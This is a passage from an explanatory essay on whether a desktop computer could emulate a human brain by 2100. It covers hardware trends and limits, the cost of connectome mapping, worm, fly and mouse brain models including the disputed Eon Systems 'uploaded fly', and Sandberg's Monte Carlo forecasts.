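| Bandwidth of fast memory | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 11 petabytes/s or more | at least 6,000 times |

The desktop is faster than an H100 at ordinary arithmetic but has less than half the graphics memory. Its main memory can hold up to 256 gigabytes, but the emulation would still need 12,000 to 20,000 times as much, and the processor can read that memory at only about 0.09 terabytes per second. Even if the whole brain fitted there, simulating one second of its activity would take about 34 hours. Solid-state drives hold far more for the same money, but the fastest consumer drives read only about 14 gigabytes per second. A single drive would take nine days to deliver the data for one second of activity, and longer in practice, because the synapses that fire together are scattered across the drive.

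A 2026 desktop is about fast enough to emulate a mouse brain, but it has only an eighth to a quarter of the memory it would need, even counting its slower memory.

The desktop is ten times too slow to reach Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s in ordinary arithmetic, but it comes closer in the dense, low-precision arithmetic that suits AI. The rest of this section is mostly about whole-brain emulation, because its hardware obstacles are much larger.

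### The memory wall

For decades engineers have found it easier to make chips calculate faster than to get data to them faster. They call this gap the memory wall. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the peak speed of leading hardware has typically tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, over twenty years speed would grow about 59,000-fold, memory bandwidth 110-fold and link bandwidth 29-fold.

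Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004 and performed 41 trillion FLOP/s. El Capitan has 540 times as much memory, 5.4 petabytes, but is about 42,400 times as fast. The Earth Simulator already had only a quarter of a byte for each operation per second, compared with Moravec's ratio of one byte, and El Capitan has about three thousandths of a byte.

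This problem affects brain models more than most programs, because brain models do little arithmetic on each piece of data they fetch. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Kunkel and colleagues that found the links between processors to be a key bottleneck for networks of spiking neurons. Cremonesi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020 for every kind of neuron model they examined, from the simplest point neurons to multi-compartment cells.

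Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated the problem in 2008. Memory chips' response time was improving only tenfold every 19 years, a quarter as fast as the amount of memory per dollar. They suggested that emulations might have to run on many small processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few powerful ones that spend their time waiting for data.

### Closing a gap of 20,000

The growth rates give a first estimate of the date. Suppose that a desktop in 2026 counts as one H100-equivalent and that an emulation needs 20,000, the central figure in the 2026 essay. If hardware improves by a factor r every two years, the time to close the gap is

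years = 2 × ln(20,000) / ln(r)

| What has to grow 20,000-fold | Growth in two years | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 3.0 | 18 | 2044 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 | 42 | 2068 |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 | 59 | 2085 |

All three dates fall before 2100. The machine needs enough of everything, but the 2068 date for memory bandwidth is probably more relevant than the last date, which depends on the 1.4-fold rate for links between separate chips. Those links matter a great deal when 20,000 chips share the work, but a desktop would have to use a handful, so most spikes would never leave the chip they started on. A direct comparison with the RTX 5090 gives a similar answer. Its bandwidth would have to grow about 6,000-fold, which would take 37 years, until 2063. If scattered reading reaches only 10 to 30 per cent of the maximum bandwidth, the date moves to between 2068 and 2073.

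This calculation is too optimistic for two reasons. First, most of the 20,000 chips are needed for their memory capacity, and none of the three growth rates measures capacity. Second, the rates are for leading hardware, regardless of price. Part of the growth came from building larger chips that draw more power and sell for tens of thousands of dollars. A desktop has a fixed budget and can draw only as much power as a wall socket supplies, so it gains only from improvements in performance per dollar and per watt.

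### The same sum at desktop prices

A footnote in Sandberg and Bostrom's report gives a rough starting point for speed. In 2008, people were arguing over whether consumer graphics cards already cost as little as 20 cents per billion FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar. Seventeen years later, the RTX 5090 provided ten times as many FLOP/s per dollar at its launch price. Threefold growth every two years would have multiplied speed more than 11,000 times over that period.

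A tenfold improvement in seventeen years probably understates the trend. The 2008 figure was disputed and may have been too favorable, expensive cards give less speed per dollar than mid-range ones, and neither price is adjusted for inflation. But it is a reasonable slow case to compare with the fast one.

The price of memory has also fallen more slowly than Sandberg and Bostrom forecast. Their trend line implies a price of about $24 per gigabyte in 2008, and by the middle of 2025 desktop memory cost about $3 per gigabyte. At that rate the price falls tenfold in about nineteen years, whereas their forecast assumed 4.8. Prices have since risen because makers of memory chips moved production towards the fast memory that AI data centres buy, and the resulting shortage has made desktop memory much more expensive in 2026 than it was a year earlier. Shortages of this kind normally end when new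 factories open, so this one is weak evidence about prices in 2060, but it has set the trend back some years.

| Requirement | Growth needed from a 2026 desktop | Date at the fast rate | Date at the slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10 times | 2030 | 2043 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 10,000 times | 2043 | 2094 |
| 3 to 5 petabytes of memory | 12,000 to 20,000 times | 2046–2047 | 2103–2107 |

At the fast rate, speed triples every two years and memory grows tenfold every 4.8 years. At the slow rate, speed grows tenfold every seventeen years and memory grows tenfold every nineteen. The memory row starts from 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Starting from the graphics card's 32 gigabytes would add four or five years at the fast rate and about seventeen at the slow one.

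The forecast for a copied brain on a desktop by 2100 depends a lot on how fast the price of memory falls. If it falls as fast as it did before 2007, a desktop will have enough memory before 2050. If the pace since 2008 continues, a desktop in 2100 will still have slightly too little. An intermediate rate, tenfold every ten years, would put the date in the late 2060s. Deleting the weakest synapses might cut the memory needed by half or more, if the emulation still worked afterward, but at the post-2008 pace each halving would bring the date forward by only about six years.

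In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) fitted S-shaped curves, which rise exponentially and then level off, to historical figures for computing power per dollar, and used them to generate thousands of possible futures. The choice of data made a large difference. Computing power levelled off too soon for a brain emulation in 20 per cent of the futures with one set of historical data and in 51 per cent with another. Sandberg assumed that a project would have between a million and a billion dollars to spend on computing. A desktop costs only a few thousand, so on the same curves computing power would more often level off before a desktop could run an emulation.

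### What a household socket allows

Prices can keep falling for a long time, but a household socket will still supply only 1.5 kilowatts. The number of operations a chip performs per joule therefore limits its speed.

The RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so it performs about 1.8 × 10^11 operations per joule. A desktop that used all 1,500 watts for calculation at that efficiency would reach 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^15 FLOP/s would require chips about four times as efficient, and reaching the 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s needed for the emulation would require chips 1,100 to 3,700 times as efficient. With today's chips, the emulation would draw 1.6 to 5.5 megawatts for the arithmetic alone.

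Thermodynamics leaves plenty of room for improvement. By Landauer's principle, a 1,500-watt machine at room temperature can erase at most about 5 × 10^23 bits per second. At 10^18 FLOP/s, that allows half a million bit erasures per operation, and an efficient circuit for adding or multiplying two numbers should need far fewer. Present chips use about two billion times the Landauer minimum for each operation. But conventional transistors can't approach that minimum, because each one needs a signal strong enough to stand out from random thermal noise, and the wires between them take energy to charge.

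In a 2004 study summarised by Sandberg and Bostrom, DeBenedictis tried to estimate where chip trends would end. He identified heat as the main obstacle for large parallel machines from about the 2010s or 2020s onwards, and argued that designers could achieve 5 to 8 trillion FLOP/s for each dollar of yearly cost, counting electricity and a share of the purchase price. A $3,000 desktop that lasts three years and runs day and night at 1,500 watts costs about $3,000 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, two-thirds of it for electricity. DeBenedictis's figure then gives 1.5 to 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is well above Carlsmith's 10^15 but 12 to 70 times too slow for the emulation. The estimate is old and concerns supercomputers, so it deserves only modest weight. Still, the RTX 5090 is currently about 70 to 110 times below it on the same accounting, which suggests that conventional chips can still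 improve a good deal, though perhaps not by thousands of times.

Long-range forecasts of computing power often omit this limit. In Sandberg's median future, a dollar buys 7.7 × 10^26 instructions per second in 2100. A $3,000 desktop would then perform 2 × 10^30 instructions per second, several million times the number of bits it could erase each second on a household electricity supply. Sandberg modelled energy separately from price and ignored the cost of electricity, and he notes that his efficiency curves begin to meet the Landauer limit after 2050. Progress past that point would need reversible computing, in which circuits never erase information and so avoid the minimum release of heat. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the best reversible circuits in 2008 still gave off a hundred times more heat than was theoretically necessary.

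The limits of present chips may not be final. Moravec pointed out that experienced engineers had announced the end of progress before. In the mid-1970s they expected trouble when the details on a chip shrank to three micrometres, about the wavelength of the light then used to print them. In 1996 newspapers and journals repeated the warning for a tenth of a micrometre. Both times, manufacturers found solutions in unused research from their own laboratories, because there was a lot of money to be made. Sandberg and Bostrom add that computing has already continued through several changes of basic technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and list possible successors such as superconducting logic, optical computing and molecular electronics.

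That record is encouraging but limited evidence. Shrinking a transistor used to make it cheaper and faster and cut its power use, but the slow rates in the previous table suggest that desktop buyers now gain less from it. Moravec's favourite successor to the transistor, a switch based on the interference of electron waves, has not replaced it in nearly thirty years. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that growth was more likely to end for economic reasons than physical ones, for instance because factories became too expensive or customers stopped wanting faster machines. They also worried that consumer computers might develop in ways that don't suit emulation, such as towards lower power use. The 2026 memory shortage is a small example of a related risk, that data centres will outbid desktop buyers.

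### The brain's twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts. A desktop can draw 75 times as much, so the laws of physics allow a machine with human abilities to run on a household socket. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise argue that suitable hardware can exist because brains do, but that it remains uncertain whether people can build it cheaply.

The argument is strong for a machine that can do what a brain does, but weaker for a program that copies how the brain does it, because the program has to calculate physical processes that simply happen in a neuron. For example, when ions flow through a channel in a cell membrane, the voltage changes, and a digital chip has to calculate that change step by step. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulations use far more energy than a living brain, and in some they use more than the world's present electricity production.

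Neuromorphic hardware, such as Intel's Hala Point, is event-driven and designed to recover some of the brain's advantage by keeping each synapse's data beside the circuit that uses it. This directly addresses the memory wall, because data no longer has to cross from one chip to another for every update. It may also ease the heat problem. DeBenedictis had accepted that machines made mostly of memory could stay dense and cool. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulations would not benefit, because a brain model would have to update most of its stored values at every step, but this objection is much weaker for event-driven synapses.

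Existing neuromorphic hardware saves power, but it doesn't run neurons with the electrical detail that the emulation estimates assume. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 has a million neurons and 256 million synapses, and IBM reported that it runs on about 70 milliwatts. Matching the brain's 170 trillion synapses would take about 660,000 of these chips, which would use about 46 kilowatts, only about thirty times the 1,500 watts a desktop can draw. Carrying spikes between the chips would take additional power, and TrueNorth's synapses are too simple to learn. The newer Hala Point has more flexible neurons and supports learning. It draws up to 2,600 watts, so 1,500 watts would run about 74 billion of its synapses, or one for every 2,300 in a human brain.

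Designers of AI chips are pursuing a related idea, computing in memory, in which arithmetic is done inside or beside the memory cells. IBM reported in 2023 that its NorthPole chip used a twenty-fifth as much energy to recognise images as a graphics chip made with similar manufacturing technology. NorthPole achieves this by keeping everything it needs in 224 megabytes of memory on the chip. Storing three petabytes would take more than 13 million such chips, so this kind of design would help run a copied brain on a desktop only if memory close to the processor became thousands of times denser and cheaper.

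## How far has the copying of brains got?

No one has yet completely emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, although biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986 and Zanichelli and colleagues note that consumer hardware easily meets the needs of a worm model.

According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary that accompanies Zanichelli and colleagues' report, the main barrier to better brain models is a lack of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. A program needs to include which neurons connect, how strongly each synapse acts, how each neuron responds to its inputs, and how all of this changes with experience. Mapping the connections has become much cheaper, but progress in finding out what they do has been slower.

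### Mapping the wiring

To map the worm's nervous system, John White and his colleagues cut several animals into thin sections, photographed them under an electron microscope, and followed every neuron from picture to picture with coloured pens. They had tried a computer, but its 64 kilobytes of memory were not enough. The project took 15 years and produced a composite map of five animals, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the project cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices.

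The main steps are the same today, except that software now traces the neurons through the images and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. Proofreading matters because a single false join fuses two neurons into one, and a single missed join cuts off a branch with all its synapses. Faster microscopes and better tracing software have cut the cost to about $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish.

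The largest finished maps are of the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a complete map of a female fly's brain, covering 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The brain is smaller than a poppy seed, but The New York Times (2024) reported that it contains about 150 metres of wiring. Two later maps also include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

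Researchers have densely mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The largest from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2 per cent of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. They have also imaged a similar volume of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, but have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

### What a map of a mouse or human brain would cost

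In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. According to Schons, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The work might take 17 years. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough.

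In Wellcome's estimate, proofreading alone costs between $100 and $300 per neuron, while Schons's whole project would cost about $1.40 per neuron. Since proofreading makes up more than 95 per cent of the Wellcome estimate, reaching Schons's figure depends mainly on whether software can replace human proofreaders. But his total is also lower than Wellcome's figure for imaging, so he needs cheaper microscopy as well.

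He expects to get it from expansion microscopy. Researchers fill the tissue with a polymer that swells, enlarging it up to twenty times. A light microscope normally blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, but after twentyfold swelling it can show details as small as about 12 nanometres in the original brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a practical resolution of about 20 nanometres, which is enough to trace neurons in mouse cortex. Researchers can also use the method to label particular proteins, which barely show up in electron microscope images.

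Schons relies on two further advances for the tracing. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has developed protein barcodes that give each neuron its own colour under the microscope, so software can recognise separate fragments as parts of the same cell. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that, according to Schons, can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour.

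At that speed, a whole mouse brain, about 500 cubic millimetres, would take 7.4 million hours. If these are hours of human checking, a $100 million budget would pay less than $14 an hour, even with nothing spent on imaging. Schons's estimate therefore seems to depend on barcodes or better software removing much of the remaining work. It also combines results that researchers have so far achieved only separately. The experiments that quickly imaged entire mouse brains used a lower resolution than tracing requires.

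A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and, by the figures in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, about 3,000 times the volume. Schons's $100 million therefore becomes $120 billion if the cost depends on the number of neurons, or $300 billion if it depends on volume. The Wellcome estimate, scaled by number of neurons, becomes $9 trillion to $26 trillion. The summary uses a budget of $100 billion for a human connectome, which requires a cost of just over a dollar per neuron. Elsewhere it lists a complete human emulation project at $10 billion or more, but $10 billion would pay for the map only if the cost fell to about 12 cents per neuron.

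Storage is also a problem, because images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression methods shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave 16 to 22 million terabytes. A running emulation needs only the few thousand terabytes that describe the neurons and synapses, but the tracing software has to process the images first.

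Scanning also destroys the brain, so researchers who find afterwards that they failed to label an important molecule must start again with another brain. That would be a disaster for someone who wanted to copy a particular person, but it would only add to the expense of a project that needed a generic human mind.

### Inferring what the wiring does

A connectome shows how many synapses one neuron makes onto another, but not how strongly those synapses act, which receptors the receiving cell has, or how near that cell is to firing. Most maps also miss many gap junctions.

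Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report in their review that the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapses with. The worm can make more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that often work this way, but none of the worm models in the review includes them.

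One remedy is to record the living brain before mapping it, then adjust the model until its activity matches the recording. But nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain, half of a worm's neurons, and roughly a million neurons in a mouse, which is just over 1 per cent of its total. Most of these recordings use calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when they are active. It typically captures one to thirty images per second, too few to show individual spikes in many kinds of neuron.

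Recording every neuron in a mammal may never be practical, because the animal has to stay alive while the instruments reach deep into its brain. Microscopes can image dead tissue for as long as necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply that relation to maps of larger brains. Nobody knows whether rules learned from flies and fish would hold for human cortex.

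The approach has worked in part of the fly's visual system. Researchers took the wiring of the circuit that detects motion, guessed what task it performs, and trained a model of it by adjusting the neurons' unknown properties until the model could perform that task. According to the Tübingen AI Center's *Researchers combine the power of artificial intelligence and the wiring diagram*, the model could predict the activity of every neuron in the circuit. The method depends on a good guess about what the circuit is for, which is much harder to make for most of the human cortex.

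Models of this kind can also be sensitive to errors in the map. In the fly's compass circuit, differences between reconstructions are about as large as differences between individual flies and can make trained models fail, according to *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026).

### Learning and memory

As a brain learns, some synapses strengthen or weaken for hours or longer, and over days neurons form new synapses and lose old ones. A human emulation with fixed synapses could not form lasting memories, so it could not learn a job.

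The rules of plasticity are hard to measure because the methods that show single synapses in detail kill the brain, so researchers cannot follow the same synapse for a week while the animal learns. They can study plasticity in isolated tissue under artificial stimulation, but they don't know how well the resulting rules describe a brain in normal use. Sleep, hormones and many drugs affect how memories form, so the rules probably depend on molecular processes that simple models leave out.

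A recent fly model shows how much learning depends on modelling the rest of the brain accurately. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) uses a network of 172,433 simple neurons to control a simulated body. The researchers allowed one class of synapse to weaken whenever the fly received a punishment signal. After punishment paired with an odour, none of 20 simulated flies approached the odour. But none of the 20 flies punished without the odour approached it either, so the first group had not learned to connect the odour with the punishment.

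The fault was elsewhere in the network. In a real fly, 5 to 10 per cent of the cells that encode smells respond to a given odour. In the model, 68 per cent did, and about as many kept firing when there was no odour. Minnick and colleagues then reduced one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength. After that change, simulated flies that had received the odour and the punishment together avoided the odour, and all 20 that had received only the punishment approached it. The researchers knew what to correct because others had measured these cells in living flies, but no such measurements exist for most of the human brain.

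### The worm

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is among the most complete worm models. It represents 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each divided into many compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body sends sensory signals back to the nervous system, a feedback loop that the older OpenWorm project had not yet achieved. The simulated worm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical.

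Zhao and colleagues compared five of the neuron models with electrical recordings from real cells, and assigned properties to the other neurons by grouping them with similar ones. They set the synapses by searching for values that reproduced recorded patterns of activity. The model does not learn, and it contains fewer than half of the worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent.

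Other researchers leave out the wiring and train models only on recordings of neural activity. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 time steps ahead, or around 15 seconds. Based on how quickly errors fell with more data, they calculated that predicting 180 steps ahead, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

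Even a perfect map would describe only one animal. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to half of their synaptic connections, and nobody knows how much these differences matter. If they matter little, researchers could build a generic emulation by averaging the maps of many worms. But that average might not work if each worm's connections work only in combination with one another.

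### The fruit fly and the 91 per cent

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the most influential fly model, a network of 127,400 identical leaky integrate-and-fire neurons based on the FlyWire map. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. The model's only free parameter is the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron's voltage.

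Press reports, including one in Futurism, say the model predicts behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. The figure probably comes from an experiment on the neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis for feeding. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
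|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model predicted correctly for 101 of 106 types, or 95 per cent. Always predicting "no extension" would have been correct for 87 per cent, because most types have no effect on the proboscis. The model's more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with only one false alarm.

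Overall, 91 per cent of the paper's 164 tested predictions agreed with experiments, or 84 per cent without this experiment. The predictions concern feeding and the grooming of the antennae, and most are yes-or-no, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether flies feed less when it is silent. The percentages do not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model can reproduce. Schons writes that the model's firing rates were in line with those of real flies, but Shiu and colleagues themselves thought its absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate.

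Within those limits the results are impressive. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons that researchers had linked to attraction would instead suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. Sugar activated the feeding neuron in every simulation until Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, after which it did so in only 1 of 100. The model fails to capture the effects of some neurons that work by inhibiting others, because every neuron in it is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. It also missed the role of a neuron that appears to depend on neuropeptides.

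### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to groom itself, and eats, while an animation shows activity in its brain. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, called the result "a copy of a biological brain".

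Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain is the model by Shiu, who now works at the company, combined with an existing model of the visual system. Simulated sugar and dust activate the corresponding sensory neurons. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads the simulated activity of a few of these and translates it into instructions such as walking forward, turning or grooming.

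Pre-built controllers then carry out the instructions. The body is a published model called NeuroMechFly, whose walking controller was trained to imitate real flies before it was connected to the brain model. The connectome therefore supplied the path from a sensation to a choice of action, but not the leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron should affect the body. The visual activity that fills much of the animation had little influence on behaviour, and Eon Systems calls it somewhat "decorative". The simulation doesn't include plasticity, hormones or hunger.

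Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a real fly coordinates its legs with about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, none of which Eon simulated. It argues that a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

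Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered with an experiment in which her team attached a model of the *worm's* connectome to a simulated fly body. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the simulated body walked like a fly. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thinks any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might do the same. Shiu largely accepted the criticism and suggested that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

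Eon's connectome may still have contributed something, since Shiu's model had already passed tests without a body. But the experiment shows that realistic walking is no evidence of a copied brain when a trained component produces it. The same doubt applies to the controller described in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which has the fly connectome as its structure but learns its behaviour through training.

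### A fly with shuffled wiring

Commenting on Brunton's work, Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said that such models need to be run again with random connections as a control. Minnick and colleagues have done this with an entirely untrained network that includes both the brain and the nerve cord. In nine arenas with walls, their simulated fly found 95 per cent of the odour sources. When they shuffled which neurons connect to which, keeping each neuron's number of connections the same, it found 18 per cent. A random walk found 7 per cent.

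The real wiring mattered, but only by supplying a single number to a hand-written rule. The rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and works out which way to turn. The number sets whether the fly approaches or avoids the odour, and how strongly. In one test the researchers removed the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, and the fly no longer found any odour source. When they then fixed the number at a constant value, the fly found every source again, so one constant could replace 4,608 neurons for this task.

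Their tests without a body are better evidence about the wiring. The researchers chose 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven pathways passed, four failed, and four worked only partly or only with additions. For example, a real fly escapes danger when a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the motor neuron for jumping. In the model the signal stopped between the two, because in the animal it passes mainly through gap junctions, which the map lacks. The signal reached the motor neuron once the researchers added a connection by hand.

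### Zebrafish, digital twins and tests of faithfulness

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent body, so researchers can film activity in most of its brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark based on one such recording, which covers more than 70,000 neurons. A program receives a stretch of the recorded activity and predicts roughly the next half-minute. The first entries were general forecasting programs that used no information about the brain's wiring. Researchers are now mapping the wiring of the same fish's brain, which will let them test whether a connectome improves the predictions.

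Stanford University plans a digital-twin project for November 2026 that will also start from activity, using recordings to train the twin. This training can produce very good predictions, and it avoids having to work out each neuron's properties from its anatomy. But the result may be only a simulation, and it may fail in situations unlike those in the recordings.

Prediction alone is therefore a weak test of a copy. Zanichelli and colleagues want standard tests that also cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, such as silencing the same neuron in the model and the animal. Interference is a good test of mechanism, because a model that gives the right outputs for the wrong reasons will often respond differently from the animal. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* sets a higher standard, under which an upload should do everything the original could, for as long as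 it runs, and respond to new situations as the original would have. Researchers have not agreed on any standard, and Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, called for one in response to the Eon announcement.

Researchers could talk to a copy of a human brain and set it problems. This would be a good test of whether the program has human abilities, but it wouldn't show that the program is an emulation, because a well-designed AI might also pass. To show that it is an emulation, they would have to compare its inner activity with that of a living human brain, but they can record single neurons only in tiny regions of a living brain.

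### The mouse cortex and a human-scale network

No complete mouse connectome exists, so builders of mouse models have to generate most of the wiring from statistics, such as how often one type of cell connects to another at a given distance. In this respect, Wissner-Gross is wrong to say that moving from a fly to a mouse is a question of scale and not of kind.

The Allen Institute in Seattle has built a well-known model of part of the mouse's visual cortex. The institute gives its size as 230,000 neurons, and Schons gives 50,000. Both figures can be right, because the most detailed version has a core of about 50,000 multi-compartment neurons surrounded by simpler ones. In 2025 Kuriyama and colleagues, including researchers from the same institute, simulated the entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with about 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation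 ran more slowly than a real brain. The work showed that a supercomputer can run a model of this size, but it did not show that the model behaves like a mouse.

The largest attempt so far is a 2024 model by Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai. It has 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain, and ran on about 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, it simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, which would have taken around ten hours. Each neuron had 600 synapses on average, for a total of about 52 trillion, less than a third of the best count for the human neocortex alone.

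The network does not copy the wiring of any individual's brain. Lu and colleagues used an MRI scan of one researcher's brain to estimate how strongly its regions are connected, but each point in such a scan covers many thousands of neurons, so they had to guess which neurons in one region connect to which in another. They adjusted the model to match brain-scan signals and reported a close match when the brain was at rest. Those signals measure blood oxygen, which reflects the combined activity of huge numbers of cells, so countless different networks could produce the same signals. Nobody has reported that the model can speak, remember or solve a problem, and there is no reason to expect it to, because a person's knowledge depends on connections that the scan cannot show.

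### What already runs on a desktop

In September 2026 hobbyists began running simulations of fly brains at home. The male fly's connectome is free to download, and *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes versions that people have put into video games, web browsers and trading programs. The *Minecraft* version has 176,422 neurons and about 6.3 million connections, which represent 90 million synapses. Its wiring fits in a 46.6-megabyte file, small enough to come with the game add-on. The neurons are simple integrate-and-fire units, as in the Shiu model. Pinheiro notes that they leave out ion channels, neuromodulators and plasticity, among other things.

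The table shows the minimum hardware needed for each kind of model. The worm and fly entries are based on Zanichelli and colleagues' finding that consumer machines can handle a worm and a single graphics processor can handle an entire insect nervous system.

| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (BAAIWorm) | 136 | Connectome, with fitted synapses | Home computer |
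| Fly (Shiu and colleagues; Eon Systems) | about 130,000 | One female fly | One graphics card |
| Fly with nerve cord (Minnick and colleagues; *Minecraft*) | about 175,000 | One female or one male fly | One graphics card |
| Mouse cortex (Kuriyama and colleagues) | 9 million | Statistics | Supercomputer |
| Human scale (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | Coarse scan and guesswork | About 14,000 graphics processors |

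A desktop could run a far more detailed model of a fly's brain than any of these. Simulating the brain with the five-compartment neurons and constantly updated synapses of the more demanding 2025 estimate would take about 4.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a twentieth of what an RTX 5090 provides. Hardware is no longer the obstacle to emulating insects, but nobody has built a fly model this detailed with realistic properties for every neuron, because nobody has measured those properties.

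The desktop flies show that a brain's wiring becomes easy to copy and share once someone has paid to map it. But a human brain has about 490,000 times as many neurons as the *Minecraft* fly and nearly two million times as many synapses, so running a fly on a desktop is little help in predicting when a human brain could run on one. The flies also don't show that simple neurons are enough for human thought. A model with integrate-and-fire neurons and fixed synapses can predict which cells make a fly extend its proboscis, but a human mind also has to learn, and no whole-brain model of any animal yet learns as the animal does.

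## When do forecasters expect a human brain to be emulated?

Forecasts for the first human brain emulation run from the late 2040s to well after 2100, and some neuroscientists doubt that it will ever happen. The best-known computer model gives a middle date of 2064, while the median answer in a 2024 survey of neuroscientists was about 2125. Part of the gap arises because the model's date assumes that emulation will eventually happen, whereas the neuroscientists could answer "never".

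### A model that draws dates at random

Sandberg's 2014 model assumes that an emulation needs a computer that some project can afford, a method of scanning a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running program. He couldn't predict when any of these would arrive, so his program drew a date for each from a range he thought reasonable and kept the latest one:

T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

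Repeating a calculation many times with random inputs is called Monte Carlo simulation. Sandberg's program generated 100,000 possible futures this way.

To find the hardware date, the program first draws a level of detail, usually within about one level of the detailed electrical models at level 5, which determines the computing power needed. It then draws a budget between a million and a billion dollars, and projects the future price of computing by fitting a curve to a random sample of historical prices. The hardware date is the year when the budget can buy enough computing power.

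Sandberg counted the other two dates from the year serious work on scanning begins, which he treated as a random year within three decades of 2014. He allowed about ten years for scanning, give or take ten, because he thought it was an engineering job comparable to sequencing the human genome. He gave neuroscience a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because he saw no way to estimate how long an open-ended scientific problem would take.

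Suppose one run draws a hardware date of 2058, a research start in 2030, 12 years for scanning and 25 for neuroscience. Scanning is ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2055, but emulation isn't possible until the hardware is ready in 2058.

The table shows results for the main version of the model and for two alternatives in the paper's appendices. The dates are based only on futures in which an emulation arrives.

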